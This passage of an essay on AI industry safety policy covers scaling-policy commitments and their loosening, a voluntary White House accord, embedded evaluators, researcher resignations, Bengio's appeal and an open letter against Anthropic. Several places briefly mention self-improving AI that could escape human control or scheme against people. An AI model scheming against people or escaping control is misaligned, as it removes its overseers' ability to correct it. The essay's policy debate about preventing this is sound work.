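The best evidence for a race to the top is the spread of written safety policies. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a promise to hold back more capable models until it had adequate safeguards. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024. Anthropic was only one cause of this spread. The British government had also asked the leading companies for such policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and outside evaluators had been promoting the idea.

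*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a longer list that Amodei gave in October 2026 in reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. He said Anthropic had supported SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, when doing so was politically dangerous. It had also put strict biological safeguards on its models, delayed its Mythos model, backed export controls, and refused to sell to companies based in China. His point was that the company had sacrificed a lot. That is good evidence of sincerity, but a sacrifice changes the industry only if other companies copy it or the law requires it of them, so SB 53 counts for more than the lost sales to Chinese companies.

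Warnings from people who build AI have also made the danger easier to believe. Some defenders of the companies argue that campaigners for a halt owe much of their success to these warnings. The warnings were also one reason MIRI turned to governments.

But standards have also fallen. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its promise to pause unilaterally from its scaling policy. Amodei defends this as necessary for flexibility. The usual argument for such a change is that a company that paused alone would fall behind without making the world much safer. Yudkowsky had made the same objection to partial bans. AI Safety Newsletter's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* describes the result as a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, which is then a reason to loosen them further.

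Other companies retreated from their safety pledges too. According to a report described in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (July 2026), companies that had once broadly prohibited military work were now selling AI to armed forces. If competition makes companies copy the leader's good practices, it can also make them drop those practices.

In September the trend may have reversed again. Amodei committed Anthropic to "embedded evaluators", outsiders with nearly the same access as employees, and Altman and Musk responded favourably to his proposals. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed safety commitments on 29 September. The commitments are voluntary, as the promise to pause was, and Amodei says they call for similar evaluators across the industry.

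So there is fair evidence that a safety-minded company can get others to adopt policies, but little evidence that those policies have slowed anyone down much yet.

### Should safety researchers stay?

In the autumn of 2026, several people who had worked closely with the companies stopped accepting the argument for being at the frontier. According to Fortune (2026), Coxon said in his resignation that Anthropic and OpenAI were more focused on beating each other and their global competitors than on safety. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, made a similar complaint but blamed competition more than any particular company. He thought it was partly luck that Anthropic had not had an incident as bad as OpenAI's.

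Yoshua Bengio, one of the researchers who made modern neural networks possible, told the UN Security Council that month that the companies admit their products could be catastrophic but say they are locked in a race. On 8 October he addressed *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) to the researchers he had trained and those who had built on his work. He rejected two versions of the companies' argument because neither country and none of the companies are prepared to build AI safely. The first is that China must not reach recursive self-improvement before the United States. The second is that each American company must get there before its rivals because it alone would use the result morally.

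In terms of the inequality, Bengio thinks *g* is close to zero, so it hardly matters whose AI comes first. The only benefit left to weigh against the harm of a faster race is *b*, the company's influence on others. He granted that staff have real reasons to stay, since they have far more information and resources than the public, but he thought their safety work was not slowing the race enough.

Bengio is still building, through LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit he founded that is trying to develop AI that will not scheme against people. He says that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. Like the Singularity Institute in 2000, he wants a small group outside the big companies to find a safer design. His plan does not require that group to finish first, as the institute's did, but he needs time to develop the design and somebody to use it once it exists.

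On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, an open letter against Anthropic. The letter says that the company warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists the organisers' three charges: that Anthropic warns of recursive self-improvement while selling it to investors as an advantage, that it dropped its commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills.

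More than a thousand people signed within a week, including Nate Soares of MIRI, who thinks nobody should build superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Given their opposing views, they cannot both be objecting to the speed of Anthropic's work. They share a fear of one company gaining too much power, which Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, also emphasised. The breadth of the list is therefore strong evidence of distrust, but not of agreement that safety-minded people should stay away from the frontier.

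An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company remained true to its vision and had tried to show that a company can build AI carefully and succeed commercially. In his second essay, from the same month, Amodei proposes a law with a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and says that Anthropic has begun to follow his proposals voluntarily.

Critics can fairly ask why a company that wants limits on the pace of AI development is moving so fast itself. Calvin's complaints included $500 billion in deals for computing power, a team designing Anthropic's own chips, and the fact that its AI now leads 26% of the company's AI development tasks. Amodei answered that these were ordinary business and came before his call to slow down. A company can consistently compete hard under the present rules while asking for stricter ones that would bind everybody. But the request has to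 be genuine, so the charge about lobbying is the most serious. Calvin had complained that a draft bill Anthropic gave to Congress would override important state laws and make it very hard for the government to block a dangerous system. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the bill better.

People who work on safety can now leave the company without losing all access to it. Benton was about to join METR, an independent group that tests AI systems and that Amodei had named as a possible embedded evaluator. An embedded evaluator can learn much of what an employee knows, and tell the public about it, without helping to build the next model. However, Anthropic let such evaluators in by choice, and until a law requires this access, a company that falls behind could decide to end it.
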